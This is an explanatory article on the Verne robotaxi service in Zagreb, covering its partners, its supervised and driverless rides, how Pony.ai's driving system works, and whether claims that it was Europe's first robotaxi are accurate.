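# The Verne robotaxi service in Zagreb

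## What is running in Zagreb, and who can ride in it?

Verne is a Croatian company that runs a taxi service with self-driving cars in Zagreb, the capital of Croatia. It sells rides in cars that drive themselves while a trained operator sits on board. Since September it has also taken invited guests on test rides without the operator. Euronews, a broadcaster, took one of these test rides and published a report on it, *Look, no hands* (2026), on 18 October 2026. Euronews called the car "Europe's first robotaxi" in the headline and wrote in the summary that "the US firm's robotaxi service is up and running", referring to the ride-hailing company Uber. In early December 2026 people in Zagreb still could not order a car with an empty driver's seat through Uber's app, though a reader of the headline and summary could easily conclude otherwise.

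A robotaxi is a car that drives itself and carries passengers on demand. People use the word for cars with or without a supervisor on board, which causes much of the confusion in the coverage. The automated driving system, made up of sensors, computers and software, decides what the car does next and steers, brakes and accelerates it.

Engineers grade these systems from 0 to 5 on a scale published by SAE International, a standards body. At Level 2, the system steers and brakes, but a human has to watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the human may look away but has to take over when the system asks. A Level 4 system needs no human backup, so it has to bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails. It drives only in set places and conditions, such as on streets its makers have mapped and below a certain speed. A robotaxi company's operating area consists of the streets and conditions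 in which it is allowed to run its cars and has prepared them to drive.

The grade describes only what a system is designed to do. A company can still put a safety operator in a car with a Level 4 system, a trained person who watches the system and can take control. A ride is supervised if a safety operator is on board and driverless if not. Driverless cars usually still have remote monitoring, which means that staff outside the car follow it over a data link. Some companies let these staff advise or even command the car, while others only let them watch, so the amount of help a remotely monitored car gets varies by company.

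### Who does what

Three companies share the work in Zagreb. Verne owns the fleet and runs the service, according to The Next Web's *Uber's first European AV rides go live in Zagreb*. Verne grew out of the group around Mate Rimac, the Croatian maker of electric supercars, and has worked on self-driving taxis since 2019. It looks after the cars, deals with the authorities, and chooses which districts to open and when.

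Pony.ai, a Chinese company founded in 2016 and listed in New York and Hong Kong, supplies the automated driving system. It has deployed its technology mostly in Chinese cities. The car is an ordinary electric SUV, the Arcfox Alpha T5, made by the Chinese manufacturer BAIC. When Uber's chief executive visited in the autumn, Verne's chief executive, Marko Pejković, said that Pony.ai provides the radars, cameras and working software, while Verne makes sure that all of it suits Europe (Poslovni dnevnik, *Prvi čovjek Ubera oduševljen vožnjom robotaksijem bez vozača u Zagrebu*, 2026).

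Verne does not intend to build its own driving system. Filip Cindrić, its director of operations, told the Croatian news agency Hina that he expects all such systems to become more or less the same in the foreseeable future, so Verne would rather work on what passengers do during the ride, such as watching films. Hina's report appeared in a regional daily as *Volan ostaje, vozača nema* (Mrazović, 2026).

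Uber offers the rides in its app and handles the rider's side of the trip. It sold its own self-driving unit years ago and now wants passengers to book other companies' robotaxis through its app, for a cut of each fare. The three firms announced their partnership on 26 March 2026, two weeks before the launch (The Next Web, 2026).

Uber has also invested in Verne or plans to. Alvarez (2026), in *First driverless robotaxi in Europe*, wrote in September that Uber planned to invest. A month later, in the interview with Hina, Pejković counted Uber among the existing investors who were ready to put in more, but he gave no figure for Uber's share. Either way, Euronews' phrase about "the US firm's" service overstates Uber's role, since Uber neither owns the cars nor supplies the self-driving system.

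### Paid rides with an operator on board

Verne sold its first rides on 8 April 2026, through its own app. According to Pony.ai's press release, *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026), the cars would run every day from 7 in the morning until 9 in the evening, in an area of about 90 square kilometres that included the wider city centre and the airport. The trade site EVwire reported in *Verne robotaxi service launches for PUBLIC in Zagreb with 9 robotaxis* (2026) that the service had nine cars, charged a fixed promotional fare of €1.99, and allowed no more than two passengers per ride and no pets. The service was commercial in the sense that customers booked and paid for their rides, but that doesn't mean the €1.99 fare covered the costs.

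Verne mentioned the operators in its launch announcement. Tech.eu's *Verne launches Europe's first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb* (2026) also mentioned them the same day, and reported that the companies wanted to remove them as soon as regulators and the companies' own safety standards allowed.

Only people whom Verne had accepted from a waiting list could use the app, although the companies had announced that "members of the public" could now book and pay for rides. A month after the launch, Pejković said in an interview carried by Claims Journal (2026) that about 300 people had access and another 4,000 were waiting, so roughly 7 percent of those who had signed up could order a car. The fleet had grown by one car to ten, according to the news agency AFP in *Europe's first commercial robotaxi service rolls out in Croatia*, published by eNCA. AFP's reporter found that the cars were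 still a rare sight on the streets. They operated in the city centre, in parts of the south and around the airport. Pejković told AFP that Verne would add each new zone only after detailed checks.

For those who got in, the ride was much like any taxi ordered through an app, with a few extra steps. Cindrić told Hina that a customer picks any starting point and destination inside the area, and the system works out the best and fastest route. When the car arrives, passengers unlock it with the app, fasten their seat belts and press a button on a touchscreen in the back, according to Total Croatia News' *Zagreb Passengers Shower Praise on Verne Robotaxi Service*.

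The operator sat behind the wheel and mostly did nothing. On AFP's ride in May, the operator was Deni Link, a Verne employee, who never had to step in. The car stopped suddenly once, when an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane, and a woman's voice that sounded recorded apologised. Cindrić, who was on board, told AFP that "most" rides went through without any intervention. This implies that operators took over on some rides, so passengers on supervised rides rely on both the system and the operator.

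Uber's customers got access to the same cars on 19 August. A customer requests an UberX or a Comfort, two of the app's usual ride types, and if a self-driving car is free the app offers it, with instructions for starting and ending the trip. The app has no separate robotaxi button. Matanović (2026), in *Zagrepčani od večeras kao prvi u Europi mogu naručiti autonomno taksi vozilo*, warned readers of the Croatian daily Jutarnji list to take the word "driverless" loosely, because a licensed operator was still at the wheel. The companies said they aimed to remove the operator but set no date.

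This second channel mainly changed who could ride. According to The Next Web, anyone in Zagreb can request a ride through the Uber app, without a separate app. The app shows the price as usual, and Verne's flat promotional fare does not apply. Customers cannot insist on a robotaxi, however. The companies did not give the fleet's size in their August announcement, but if it was still about ten cars, very few of the city's Uber requests can have led to a robotaxi ride.

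In October Verne told Hina that it had completed more than 5,000 rides since April, or about 27 a day. With ten cars in service, that is fewer than three rides per car in a fourteen-hour working day. Alvarez reported in September that the fleet had driven more than 200,000 kilometres autonomously since the launch and that the operating area had grown from 90 to more than 100 square kilometres. Dividing the distance by the number of rides gives around 40 kilometres per ride, far more than a trip across an area of this size normally takes, so the cars probably did much of their driving without customers, on the way to pickups or on tests. Alvarez gave his figure on the day the driverless rides began, so practically all of those kilometres were driven with an operator on board.

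### Test rides with nobody at the wheel

The driverless rides began on 10 September 2026, when Verne and Pony.ai removed the safety operator from cars on one 22-kilometre route. The route links Verne's headquarters and a business district with Zagreb's airport. Matanović (2026), in *Zagrebom od danas voze taksiji bez ikoga za volanom*, identifies the district as Buzin, where Verne also has its offices. Matanović wrote that the driving system makes every decision on these rides and that Verne's operators only monitor the car remotely. Hina later reported that each car has a direct link to Verne's operations centre for unforeseen situations. The rides take place under Croatia's rules for testing prototypes on public roads, which are separate from the rules for carrying paying passengers.

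Passengers in the driverless cars have less choice than customers of the paid service. The paid service's supervised cars go wherever the customer wants within an area. The driverless cars began with a single route, and Verne chooses the passengers.

Reports conflict on whether the public can book the driverless rides. The day after the start, Popa (2026) reported in The Next Web article *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software* that passengers book them through the Uber app. Matanović had reported a day earlier that the rides were not yet commercial and that nobody could order one in Verne's app or Uber's.

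Matanović is almost certainly right. On the day of the launch, Alvarez wrote of invited passengers, and so did the Slovenian car magazine Avto magazin in *Zagreb naredil velik korak proti robotaksijem* (2026). The companies used the words "test rides" in the title of their press release, *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb* (2026), which Popa's article links to. The rides were still not commercial around the beginning of October, when Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, rode to the airport in a driverless car and asked Pejković when they would be. He probably would not have asked if Uber customers had been booking the rides since September. Pejković answered that hundreds of people would try one by the end of the year, "but we still won't go commercial", and that the paid service would start the year after.

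The error could have come from writing about the two events together and assuming that the booking method for one applied to the other. Uber had started taking bookings for Verne's cars three weeks before the driverless tests, the cars carry Uber's name on the outside, and the same three companies are behind both the Uber rides and the tests. Popa also mentions the supervised Uber rides of August a few lines later.

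Verne gave journalists rides in October. Zoran Vitas of the business daily Poslovni dnevnik rode from Verne's offices to the airport on 12 October, in the rain, and described the trip in *Pogledajte kako izgleda vožnja zagrebačkim ulicama u Verne taksiju bez vozača* (Vitas, 2026). The car is limited to 80 kilometres an hour in the test phase, so it avoided the ring road, took the road towards the town of Velika Gorica and approached the airport past the old terminal. Vitas found its behaviour in the rain flawless. Hina's reporter, who covered the same stretch, used the same word and noted that the car obeyed signs, coped with junctions and never braked hard. Both were guests on a route that Verne had chosen, and Hina's report calls the ride a demonstration. Their accounts are good evidence that the cars run with nobody in the front seats and that the ride is comfortable, but much weaker evidence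 about safety, which depends on what happens over a very large number of trips.

According to Vitas, his car had no operator, unlike the paid rides that people order through Uber or Verne. He placed the operator of those rides in the front passenger seat, but AFP, The Next Web and Matanović all place that person behind the wheel. He also described his car as a two-seater, so readers could confuse it with the purpose-built two-seat robotaxi that Verne has shown but not put on the road. That vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. Vitas rode in an Arcfox that still has a steering wheel, with nobody behind it. Verne had removed the front passenger seat to make room for a large screen.

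Euronews published its report six days after Vitas's ride. Nobody could order a driverless car in either app at the time, so its team must also have travelled as guests. Euronews was right that the driver's seat was empty, but the service that was "up and running" was the other one, which had an operator in that seat.

### When the public might ride without an operator

In May, Simmonds (2026) reported in *Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service Rolls Out in Zagreb* that Verne was aiming for fully driverless operations by the end of 2026. The company has only partly met that aim, as it started driverless rides within the year but moved paid driverless rides to 2027.

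Mrazović's report for Hina has the most detail on the steps in between. Verne first wants to extend its driverless routes to more than 100 kilometres across all of Zagreb, initially as an internal service for its employees. It plans to open the service to everyone in the city in 2027, with a fleet of 30 cars, and then expand to other European cities. Pejković's remark that hundreds of people would try a driverless ride by the end of 2026 fits this plan if those people are staff and invited guests. The experience with the earlier target is a reason to treat the 2027 date as a hope.

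The streets on which a car may drive without an operator would total a little over 100 kilometres, and would reach only part of the area of more than 100 *square* kilometres where the supervised cars already work. In a square measuring ten kilometres by ten, even a sparse grid with a street every half kilometre in each direction would total about 420 kilometres. Verne says that it will keep adding driverless routes until they cover the whole operating area.

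| | Paid service | Driverless test rides |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 April 2026 in Verne's app, 19 August in Uber's | 10 September 2026 |
| Safety operator in the car | Yes | No |
| Who can ride | People with access to Verne's app, and Uber customers when a car is free | Invited guests; Verne plans a phase for its own staff |
| Where | Any two points in an area of more than 100 square kilometres | A 22-kilometre route to the airport at the start; more than 100 kilometres of routes planned |
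| Fare | €1.99 promotional fare in Verne's app at launch; price shown in Uber's app | Not on sale |

Verne also needs the city's consent. According to *Stižu nova pravila za robotaksije u Zagrebu!* in the daily Večernji list, such transport needs the local authority's approval under Croatia's road transport act. The authority must first set rules for how the vehicles may use its streets, and Zagreb had not done so.

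Zagreb proposes to add one point and one article to its decision on traffic, which would let fully automated vehicles drive on any public road in the city that is open to motor vehicles. The draft doesn't list permitted streets or districts or limit the number of cars, and it would apply to every company, including Verne's competitors. Two Croatian outlets reported the proposal on 3 December. Antunović (2026), in Jutarnji list's *Tomašević priprema grad za Rimčeve robotaksije, otvara im gotovo sve ulice!*, described the change as a precondition for commercial rides without a human operator, and tportal summarized the draft in *Zagreb mijenja pravila za Rimčeve robotaksije* (2026).

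That is generous, given that the driverless cars started in September on a single route. But the amendment was still a proposal on 3 December, and tportal called it only one of the conditions for paid driverless rides. The city has to adopt the rules and then approve the transport itself, and its draft sets no date when such rides may begin.

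## How does the car drive with nobody at the wheel?

Verne's robotaxi, which Zagreb's draft rules would allow on nearly every street, is a Chinese electric SUV with extra equipment. BAIC builds the Arcfox Alpha T5 on a platform it designed for battery cars, and it developed the robotaxi version with Pony.ai, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai begins public road testing of 7th-gen autonomous vehicles in Beijing* (2025). The two companies first showed the robotaxi at the Shanghai motor show in April 2025. The model isn't sold in Europe, according to *Croatia gets Europe's first commercial robotaxi service*, a dpa report on Newswav, so few people in Zagreb will have seen one apart from the robotaxis, which have the words "ROBO TAXI" on the roof.

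Pony.ai calls the equipment its seventh-generation system and also fits it to a Toyota and a GAC. The company wrote in *Pony.ai Accelerates Gen-7 Robotaxi Deployment with Road Testing Launch in China's Guangdong* that it had designed the system to transfer easily between car models. The system uses only automotive-grade parts, which can withstand years of heat, frost and vibration, unlike the laboratory equipment that earlier robotaxis often carried.

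### What the sensors pick up

Each Arcfox has 34 sensors. In *Pony.ai unveils seventh-generation Robotaxis at AUTO SHANGHAI 2025*, the market information service SMM lists 14 cameras, nine lidars, four radars, four microphones, two water sensors and one collision sensor. These are Pony.ai's figures for the cars it showed in China, and the Zagreb cars could differ in detail.

A lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. Light takes about two thirds of a microsecond to travel 100 metres and back. Many pulses together give a three-dimensional picture of the street. Radar does much the same with radio waves. It also measures speed directly, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo.

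| Sensor | Number | Good at | Bad at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14 | Colours, lettering, traffic lights, brake lights | Darkness, glare and dirt; measures distance only indirectly |
| Lidar | 9 | Exact distances and shapes, by day and night | Thick fog, heavy rain and spray; cannot tell a red light from a green one |
| Radar | 4 | Distance and speed, even through rain and fog | Outlines; a stopped car can look like a roadside post |
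| Microphone | 4 | Sirens and horns | Finding the source of a sound in a noisy street |

Hesai supplies four of the nine lidars. These are long-range sensors that serve as the main lidar on all of Pony.ai's seventh-generation models. The other five presumably cover the area close to the car, where a child or a bollard can be too low for a roof sensor to detect.

Pony.ai uses several kinds of sensor because they fail in different conditions. Low sun can blind a camera but hardly affects a lidar, and radar can pass through fog that blocks laser light. Pony.ai also developed a cleaning system for the sensors, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai's Gen-7 Robotaxi fleet goes into operation in Guangzhou, Shenzhen*, since mud on a lens can do as much harm as bad weather.

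The company claims that the cars detect objects 650 metres away, even in rain, snow or fog, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Pony.ai debuts new robotaxi system at Auto Shanghai* (2025). No camera or lidar can do that in thick fog, so 650 metres is probably the maximum range in clear weather. The car doesn't need that much range. At 80 kilometres an hour, the current limit for the driverless cars, it takes about 29 seconds to cover 650 metres and can stop within about 50 metres on a dry road. Vitas saw the car cope with rain, but fog would be a harder test, and the area around Zagreb's airport gets a lot of it in autumn and winter.

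### The computers and the backups

The sensors send their data to a computer that Pony.ai developed. It contains four NVIDIA Orin chips, according to *Pony.ai Announces New Generation Autonomous Driving Compute Platform*, in which the company also announced a successor with newer chips. ChinaEVHome's *Pony.ai Debuts Seventh-Gen Robotaxi with 1016 TOPS, Cuts Cost 70%* (2025) puts the computing power at 1,016 trillion operations a second, or 254 trillion per chip. This figure is the chips' maximum speed and doesn't measure how well the car drives.

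The car's computer runs NVIDIA's DriveOS, an operating system that the companies called "safety-certified" in their September press release on the driverless rides, carried by Stockwatch (2026). The certificate applies to the operating system, which shares out memory and computing time among programs, and not to Pony.ai's software, which runs on top of it and makes the driving decisions.

If the power steering or brake booster fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still steer or brake by using more force. A car with no driver needs a second way to steer and brake that works without human muscle. It also needs a second power supply, so that one blown fuse cannot disable both the main system and its backup.

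Engineers call such a design fail-operational, meaning that after a failure the car can keep driving at least long enough to stop somewhere sensible. A fail-safe machine only has to switch itself off, as a lift does when it stops between floors, but a car that did this could be left in the middle of a junction.

Pony.ai claims this ability for the Zagreb cars. Gasgoo reported that the Arcfox has the backups Level 4 requires throughout the vehicle, and that the seventh generation has 1,000 automatic safety checks and more than 20 backup mechanisms. All of this information comes from the company. It would be more useful to know how independent the backups are of each other and how long the car can drive on them, but only an outside test could show that.

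### A car in the wrong lane

AFP's ride in May included a good example of the system making a quick decision. The robotaxi stopped suddenly when an oncoming vehicle veered into the wrong lane. AFP gave no speeds or distances, but suppose both vehicles were doing 50 kilometres an hour and were 60 metres apart when the other one crossed the line.

Most self-driving systems locate the car, detect other road users, predict what they will do, choose a path and follow it. Many newer systems use one neural network for several of these steps, so the steps don't always correspond to separate parts of the program.

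To detect that a vehicle is in the wrong lane, the software needs the exact position of the car's own lane. Satellite positioning can be off by several metres between buildings, more than the width of a lane. The cars in Zagreb therefore also use HD maps, as Pejković explained during a ride that Verne filmed in March and EVwire described. An HD map records the precise positions of kerbs, lane markings and signs. The computer shifts and turns the live lidar picture until it fits the map, which typically gives the car's position to within about ten centimetres.

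Many times a second, neural networks pick out the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in the sensor data and estimate the size and position of each. The software links these results into tracks and uses them to calculate speed and direction. At 50 kilometres an hour, a vehicle that turns by five degrees moves sideways at about 1.2 metres a second, so its track bends noticeably within a few tenths of a second. Passengers can see some of this on a screen that shows the traffic around the car.

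The software then has to predict where the other vehicle is going. Its driver may be avoiding a pothole and about to swing back, or may have fallen asleep. The software cannot determine which, so it calculates several possible paths for the vehicle and gives each a probability.

It compares possible paths against these futures. In a simplified form, it multiplies the cost of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

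expected cost of a path = sum over all futures of (probability of the future × cost of the path in that future)

Suppose the other driver has an 80 percent chance of returning to the right lane. Driving on carries no penalty if that happens and a penalty of 1,000 if the cars collide, so its expected penalty is 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. Hard braking carries a penalty of 1 in either case, for the jolt and the small risk that somebody runs into the back of the car. Braking is better, even though the danger will probably pass by itself. With these numbers it stays better until the chance of a collision falls below one in a thousand. A real system also considers gentler braking or moving to the right, and its designers have to choose the penalties carefully. If they set the penalty for needless braking too low, the car will brake too often when there is no danger.

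Finally, the computer turns the path into braking and steering commands, and corrects them many times a second as the car responds. If the brakes take hold after 0.3 seconds and slow the car firmly, it stops after about 18 metres, leaving about ten metres between the two vehicles. The other driver still has to avoid a collision within that distance. If the robotaxi had reacted a second later, the two would have collided while both were moving.

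AFP's account does not show whether the stop was good driving. It would have felt sudden to passengers if the software reacted quickly and correctly, but also if it detected the danger late or overestimated it. The operator saw no need to take over, which is mildly reassuring.

On a supervised ride, Bloomberg's reporter, whose article Claims Journal carried, also saw the car overtake slow vehicles and steer smoothly round a manhole. Overtaking can be harder than stopping if it means crossing into the oncoming lane, because the software has to predict traffic many seconds ahead and, halfway through, can no longer solve every problem by braking. The reporter did not mention whether the car had to cross the centre line, so this may have been a simple lane change. The manhole was probably not marked as an obstacle on the map, so the system must have picked it out as something to avoid and found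 enough room beside it.

### How Pony.ai trains and tests the software

Programmers cannot write a rule for every driver who might stray into the wrong lane, and recordings of human driving contain few near collisions. Pony.ai's technology chief, Tiancheng Lou, said in *Pony AI Inc. Announces Unaudited Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2024 Financial Results* that the company also uses reinforcement learning and PonyWorld, a software-generated virtual environment.

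In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and gains or loses points depending on the results. Over a huge number of attempts, it learns to choose the actions that work. Mistakes on a real street could kill people, so the program has to practise in a simulation. PonyWorld is a world model, which means it has learned from data how a scene develops and how the scene changes when the car does something different. Pony.ai's driving software, which it markets as the Virtual Driver, can practise in these simulated scenes.

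A simulation could, for instance, change a harmless encounter with an oncoming car so that the car crosses into the robotaxi's lane. It could then repeat the scene thousands of times with other speeds, a wet road or a cyclist on the right, so the software would encounter more wrong-lane drivers in an afternoon than a taxi driver does in a lifetime.

Pony.ai has since released a second version, which it advertised as self-improving in *Pony.ai Launches PonyWorld 2.0, a Self-Improving Physical AI Engine for Autonomous Driving*. According to *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* (2026), the new version makes training more efficient. It finds situations that the driving software handles badly, and Pony.ai then collects more data on them.

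Only Pony.ai claims that this works as well as described. The approach is plausible, but a known weakness is that the software learns to deal with simulated drivers. If they are more polite than Zagreb's drivers, the software can do very well in the simulation and worse on the street.

For this reason, companies also test on closed tracks and public roads. By July 2025, the Arcfox had received permits for road tests in Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Beijing. In Beijing, the seventh-generation cars drove in a test zone of 225 square kilometres. Gasgoo passed on a list of situations the system is supposed to handle smoothly, including stops in narrow streets, emergency vehicles that need to get past, pedestrians who suddenly step into the road, poor light and toll booths.

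Pony.ai now runs commercial driverless services in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen (Sia, 2026, *Pony.ai, Verne begin fully driverless Robotaxi passenger trials in Zagreb*). In the September press release, the companies argued that these services had validated the safety design of the Zagreb cars. That argument is fair for the sensors, computer and backup brakes, which work the same way in any city, but weaker for predicting other people's movements, since people drive differently in Zagreb.

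### Adapting a Chinese system to Zagreb

Vitas quotes Pejković as telling journalists after their rides in October that Pony.ai had tailored its technology to Chinese cities, where the laws, traffic conditions and style of driving are substantially different. He added that the adaptation had taken some time and was by then complete.

Some of this work involved simple traffic rules. In China, as in the United States, drivers may often turn right at a red light. In Croatia they normally may not, so the companies had to change the software, Pejković said in the March video. Such a mistake is easy to describe and correct, and the corrected rule then applies at every junction.

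A larger part of the work went into the map. Cindrić told Hina that the companies had put "absolutely every sign", pedestrian crossing, cycle path and tram track into the system (Mrazović). The tracks are especially useful because a tram cannot leave its rails, so the software can predict its path, including how far its body swings out in a bend. The software still has to allow for the tram's long braking distance, and for passengers who step straight onto the road where a stop has no platform.

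A map goes out of date when workers move a sign or dig up a street, so the car still has to recognise what is actually there. According to Hina, the car also takes weather, road conditions and closures into account when planning its route.

This kind of adaptation continues after the launch. In the March video, for example, the car slowed to 40 kilometres an hour when it should only have slowed to 70. The operator on board, Dario, reported the error immediately, and Pejković said such things take a very long time to fix. EVwire doesn't give a cause, but a wrong speed limit in the map or a misread sign would explain it. Slowing down too much could be dangerous because a driver following at 70 might not expect it.

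Pejković said in the same video that the cars had improved a great deal in the four or five months since tests began in Zagreb, but that there was still a lot to improve. This is more believable than the October statement that the adaptation was complete, because every new district has junctions the system hasn't driven through before.

Verne sees Zagreb's narrow, cobbled streets as a source of valuable data, according to Bloomberg. Two drivers who meet in such a street often have to work out who goes first, with a flash of the headlights or a wave of the hand. A robotaxi cannot wave, and it has to infer from small movements whether the other car is giving way. The public accounts of the driverless rides do not describe this skill. The airport route runs through the southern outskirts, far from the old town, so the cars have not yet driven Zagreb's hardest streets without an operator.

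Other drivers also have to adapt to the car. Siniša Pavić, who took a driverless ride in October, reported in Novi list's *Vozili smo se zagrebačkim robotaksijem* (2026) that some drivers honk at it because it obeys the traffic rules, but more of them stare at the empty driver's seat and then smile. Impatient drivers are also a safety risk because they may overtake the robotaxi in a dangerous place.

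### What changes when the operator gets out

On a driverless ride, the car itself must detect a fault, determine what it can still do, and choose a place to stop. Ideally, it stops at the roadside, out of traffic. If the fault is too serious for that, it has to brake in its lane with the hazard lights on, which is safer than driving on but can still cause a rear-end collision.

Pony.ai promises that its cars can still pull over safely after a fault, but a self-check in an earlier version of its driving software could shut down the automated driving system while the car was moving. The check compared location data and, in rare cases, mistook a tiny rounding error for a real mismatch. The fault was discovered on a test run, and in 2022 the company filed a recall report with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator.

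The recall concerned older cars and software, so it is not evidence of a defect in Zagreb, but its lesson applies to any driverless car. Each of the 1,000 checks in the current system can catch a real fault or raise a false alarm. With no operator to take the wheel, the car has to make a controlled stop after an alarm, and the part of the system that carries out the stop has to keep working when the main part fails.

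Pejković confirmed in the March video that Verne's remote staff cannot drive the car, so they could not take over in such a case. When the car isn't sure what to do, it can call a remote operator, who selects the right action, for example by confirming that it may pass. If a delivery van blocked the lane and the car could get round it only by crossing a solid line, the car would wait for the operator to look at the scene and approve the manoeuvre, then steer round by itself. EVwire compared this to the practice at Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, and noted that Tesla's staff can also drive its cars remotely at low speed.

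Pejković was describing a plan for after the operators left. In September, Matanović and Alvarez mentioned only remote monitoring. This fits Pejković's account if monitoring includes answering queries the car sends, but Verne may have changed the arrangement since March.

Remote help of this kind is compatible with Level 4 because the car waits in a safe position for the answer. In an emergency, help would come too late, so the system on board has to respond alone. In the example above, the encounter on AFP's ride would have been over in two or three seconds, before someone in an office could have understood the picture on the screen.

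If a car breaks down across a tram track and nobody can steer it remotely, someone from Verne has to go there and move it.

A lost data link should be less serious. Pejković explained in the video that the car can drive without an internet connection, so it can still steer and brake in a mobile dead spot. But staff can no longer see what is happening, the car cannot send them questions, and a passenger who presses the support button may not reach anyone. An operator could let the car finish its trip or make it pull over after a certain time. EVwire's account of the video does not specify which Verne has chosen.

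### The ride from the back seat

In the March video, one of the supervised cars arrives locked, with a code such as V45 on its side so that customers can find the right one. A loudspeaker message in Croatian asks them to unlock it with the Verne app. Inside, they can choose between Croatian and English on the rear screen, adjust the air conditioning and call support. They can also press a button to request that the car pull over before the destination, for example if they feel unwell.

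At the time of the video, passengers could not open the left-hand door, which faces the traffic when the car stops at the kerb, so they had to get out on the right. At the end of the ride, the screen showed the view from the right-hand camera, which helps them avoid opening the door in front of a cyclist.

The driverless cars have a different cabin. As Alvarez described, the space where the front passenger seat used to be holds a touchscreen console, storage and charging points, in addition to the large display, which shows a greeting and the route. The console's support and pull-over buttons may be laid out differently from those on the screen in the video.

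Pavić (2026), in *Iskušali smo robotaksi*, gave the fullest account of starting a driverless ride. The car will not move until the passenger has fastened the seat belt and, Hina adds, all the doors are shut. Pavić then slid a white dot from left to right across a small screen beside the seat, and the car set off. A Verne employee, Martina Zubčić Dušak, had explained the controls beforehand. A ride taken after personal instruction doesn't show how well a tired traveller from the airport would manage alone, or what they would do if the car stopped unexpectedly.

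The ride from Verne's offices to the airport took about 17 minutes. The companies give the route's length as 22 kilometres, which probably includes both directions. Otherwise the car would have had to average close to its test-phase top speed of 80 kilometres an hour, despite traffic lights and junctions.

The car still has a steering wheel and pedals in front of the empty driver's seat. Cindrić told Hina that the car must have them for now. Passengers can listen to music, watch films or play a game on the screen. One of the songs has an Italian title that means roughly "ten cars under the moon", a reference to Verne's original fleet. Zubčić Dušak told Pavić that Pejković wrote the song.

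## Was this Europe's first robotaxi?

Pony.ai, Verne, Uber and Euronews have all announced a European first in Zagreb, but they meant different things by it. In April, Pony.ai called the paid rides "Europe's first commercial robotaxi service" in the press release *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service*, and Pejković said much the same there.

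In September, Pony.ai and Verne claimed another first in *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb*, this time for carrying passengers on public roads in a fully driverless robotaxi. At the end of the release, Verne also claimed to have launched "Europe's first robotaxi service" in April. Omitting the word "commercial" makes this a much bigger claim, because the service must then have come before every free trial as well as every paid one.

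Uber made the smallest claim. When the cars joined its app in August, the companies said Zagreb was the first European city where people could book a self-driving car through Uber, according to AsiaOne's *Uber launches autonomous rides in Zagreb, its first in Europe* (2026). AutoTechInsight's *Uber, Verne and Ponyai. launch autonomous rides in Zagreb* uses nearly identical wording. The claim covers only rides booked through Uber, so it would be true even if other companies had already been selling robotaxi rides in Europe.

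Euronews went furthest. It left out both "commercial" and "service" and called the car itself "Europe's first robotaxi".

In the spring, AFP, in a report published by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, and dpa, in a report on Newswav, attributed the claim to the people running the service. The text of The Next Web's *Europe's first commercial robotaxi service is live in Zagreb* (2026) did too, though its headline stated the claim as fact. By September, Alvarez and Popa were repeating the April claim as fact in their articles. Neither of Pony.ai's two press releases compares Zagreb with any other European service, so they don't help verify the claim.

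Whether Verne was Europe's first robotaxi service depends on what "first" means. It could mean the first to carry passengers in a self-driving vehicle on public roads, to let the public book rides, to charge a fare, or to drive with nobody on board who can take over. It could also mean the first to do all of these in the same service.

### Passengers had been riding in self-driving vehicles for a decade

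PostBus, the Swiss bus company, began carrying the public in two small self-driving shuttles in the town of Sion in June 2016. The rides were free, the shuttles were slow, and an attendant was always on board. They followed a fixed route, so they were not taxis.

Self-driving cars that passengers could order came two years later. In 2018 the transport company Transdev and the carmaker Renault started a trial near Rouen, France, using electric Renault Zoes that picked people up at set stops. A safety driver sat in each car.

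In August of the same year Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, began a trial in Innopolis, a small university town some 700 kilometres east of Moscow. About 100 people agreed to take part, and they could use a Telegram chatbot to order a ride to the university, the stadium, the business centre or blocks of flats. Yandex used two cars and charged nothing, and a safety engineer rode in the passenger seat. It titled its announcement "Yandex Launches the First Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service in Europe", which is almost exactly the claim Verne made nearly eight years later.

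Innopolis lies well west of the Urals, which geographers usually treat as the edge of Europe. Even if Russia is excluded, the earlier trial near Rouen contradicts the claim to "Europe's first robotaxi service". The claim holds only if a free trial for a limited group doesn't count as a service, and in that case it should have kept the word "commercial".

### Moscow charged a fare in 2023

The April claim is harder to judge, since it only has to beat services that charged money.

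The British bus company Stagecoach sold tickets for self-driving buses on the edge of Edinburgh from May 2023. The full-sized buses ran to a timetable with a driver at the wheel. This is the earliest well-known case of passengers paying for a self-driving ride in Europe, though they were riding a bus rather than a taxi.

Three weeks later, on 7 June 2023, Yandex launched a robotaxi in Yasenevo, a district in southwestern Moscow. A ride cost a flat 100 rubles, then worth $1.23, and the cars ran from 7 a.m. to 1 a.m., according to TASS's *Yandex launches trial of AI-controlled robo-taxi in Moscow neighborhood*. Customers ordered through Yandex's ordinary taxi app but had to register for the trial in advance. UrduPoint's *Russia's Yandex Says Launches Self-Driving Taxi In Moscow In Test Mode* adds that the car took one adult at a time and stopped at about 40 points in the district. A test driver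 was always on board, as Russian law required.

This was two years and ten months before Verne sold its first ride. At the start, both services charged a low flat fare that can hardly have covered the costs, accepted only people who had signed up beforehand, and kept a human in the car.

There are two arguments for not counting Moscow. The first is that Yandex called its service a trial, while Verne called its service commercial from the first day. The companies did promise their customers different things, but the label isn't a very good test of who was first, because a company can choose either word. The Yasenevo service qualifies as commercial if that means customers book and pay. If a commercial service is one whose fares cover its costs, there is no evidence that Zagreb qualifies either.

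The other argument is that Verne's service was much more like a taxi than Yandex's. Verne's customers could travel between any two points in a 90-square-kilometre area, including the airport, and could bring someone along. Yandex's customers travelled alone between fixed stops in one district. This argument is stronger, because a taxi differs from a bus mainly in going where the passenger wants. But it only shows that Verne's service was better, since people had already paid for self-driving taxi rides in Moscow.

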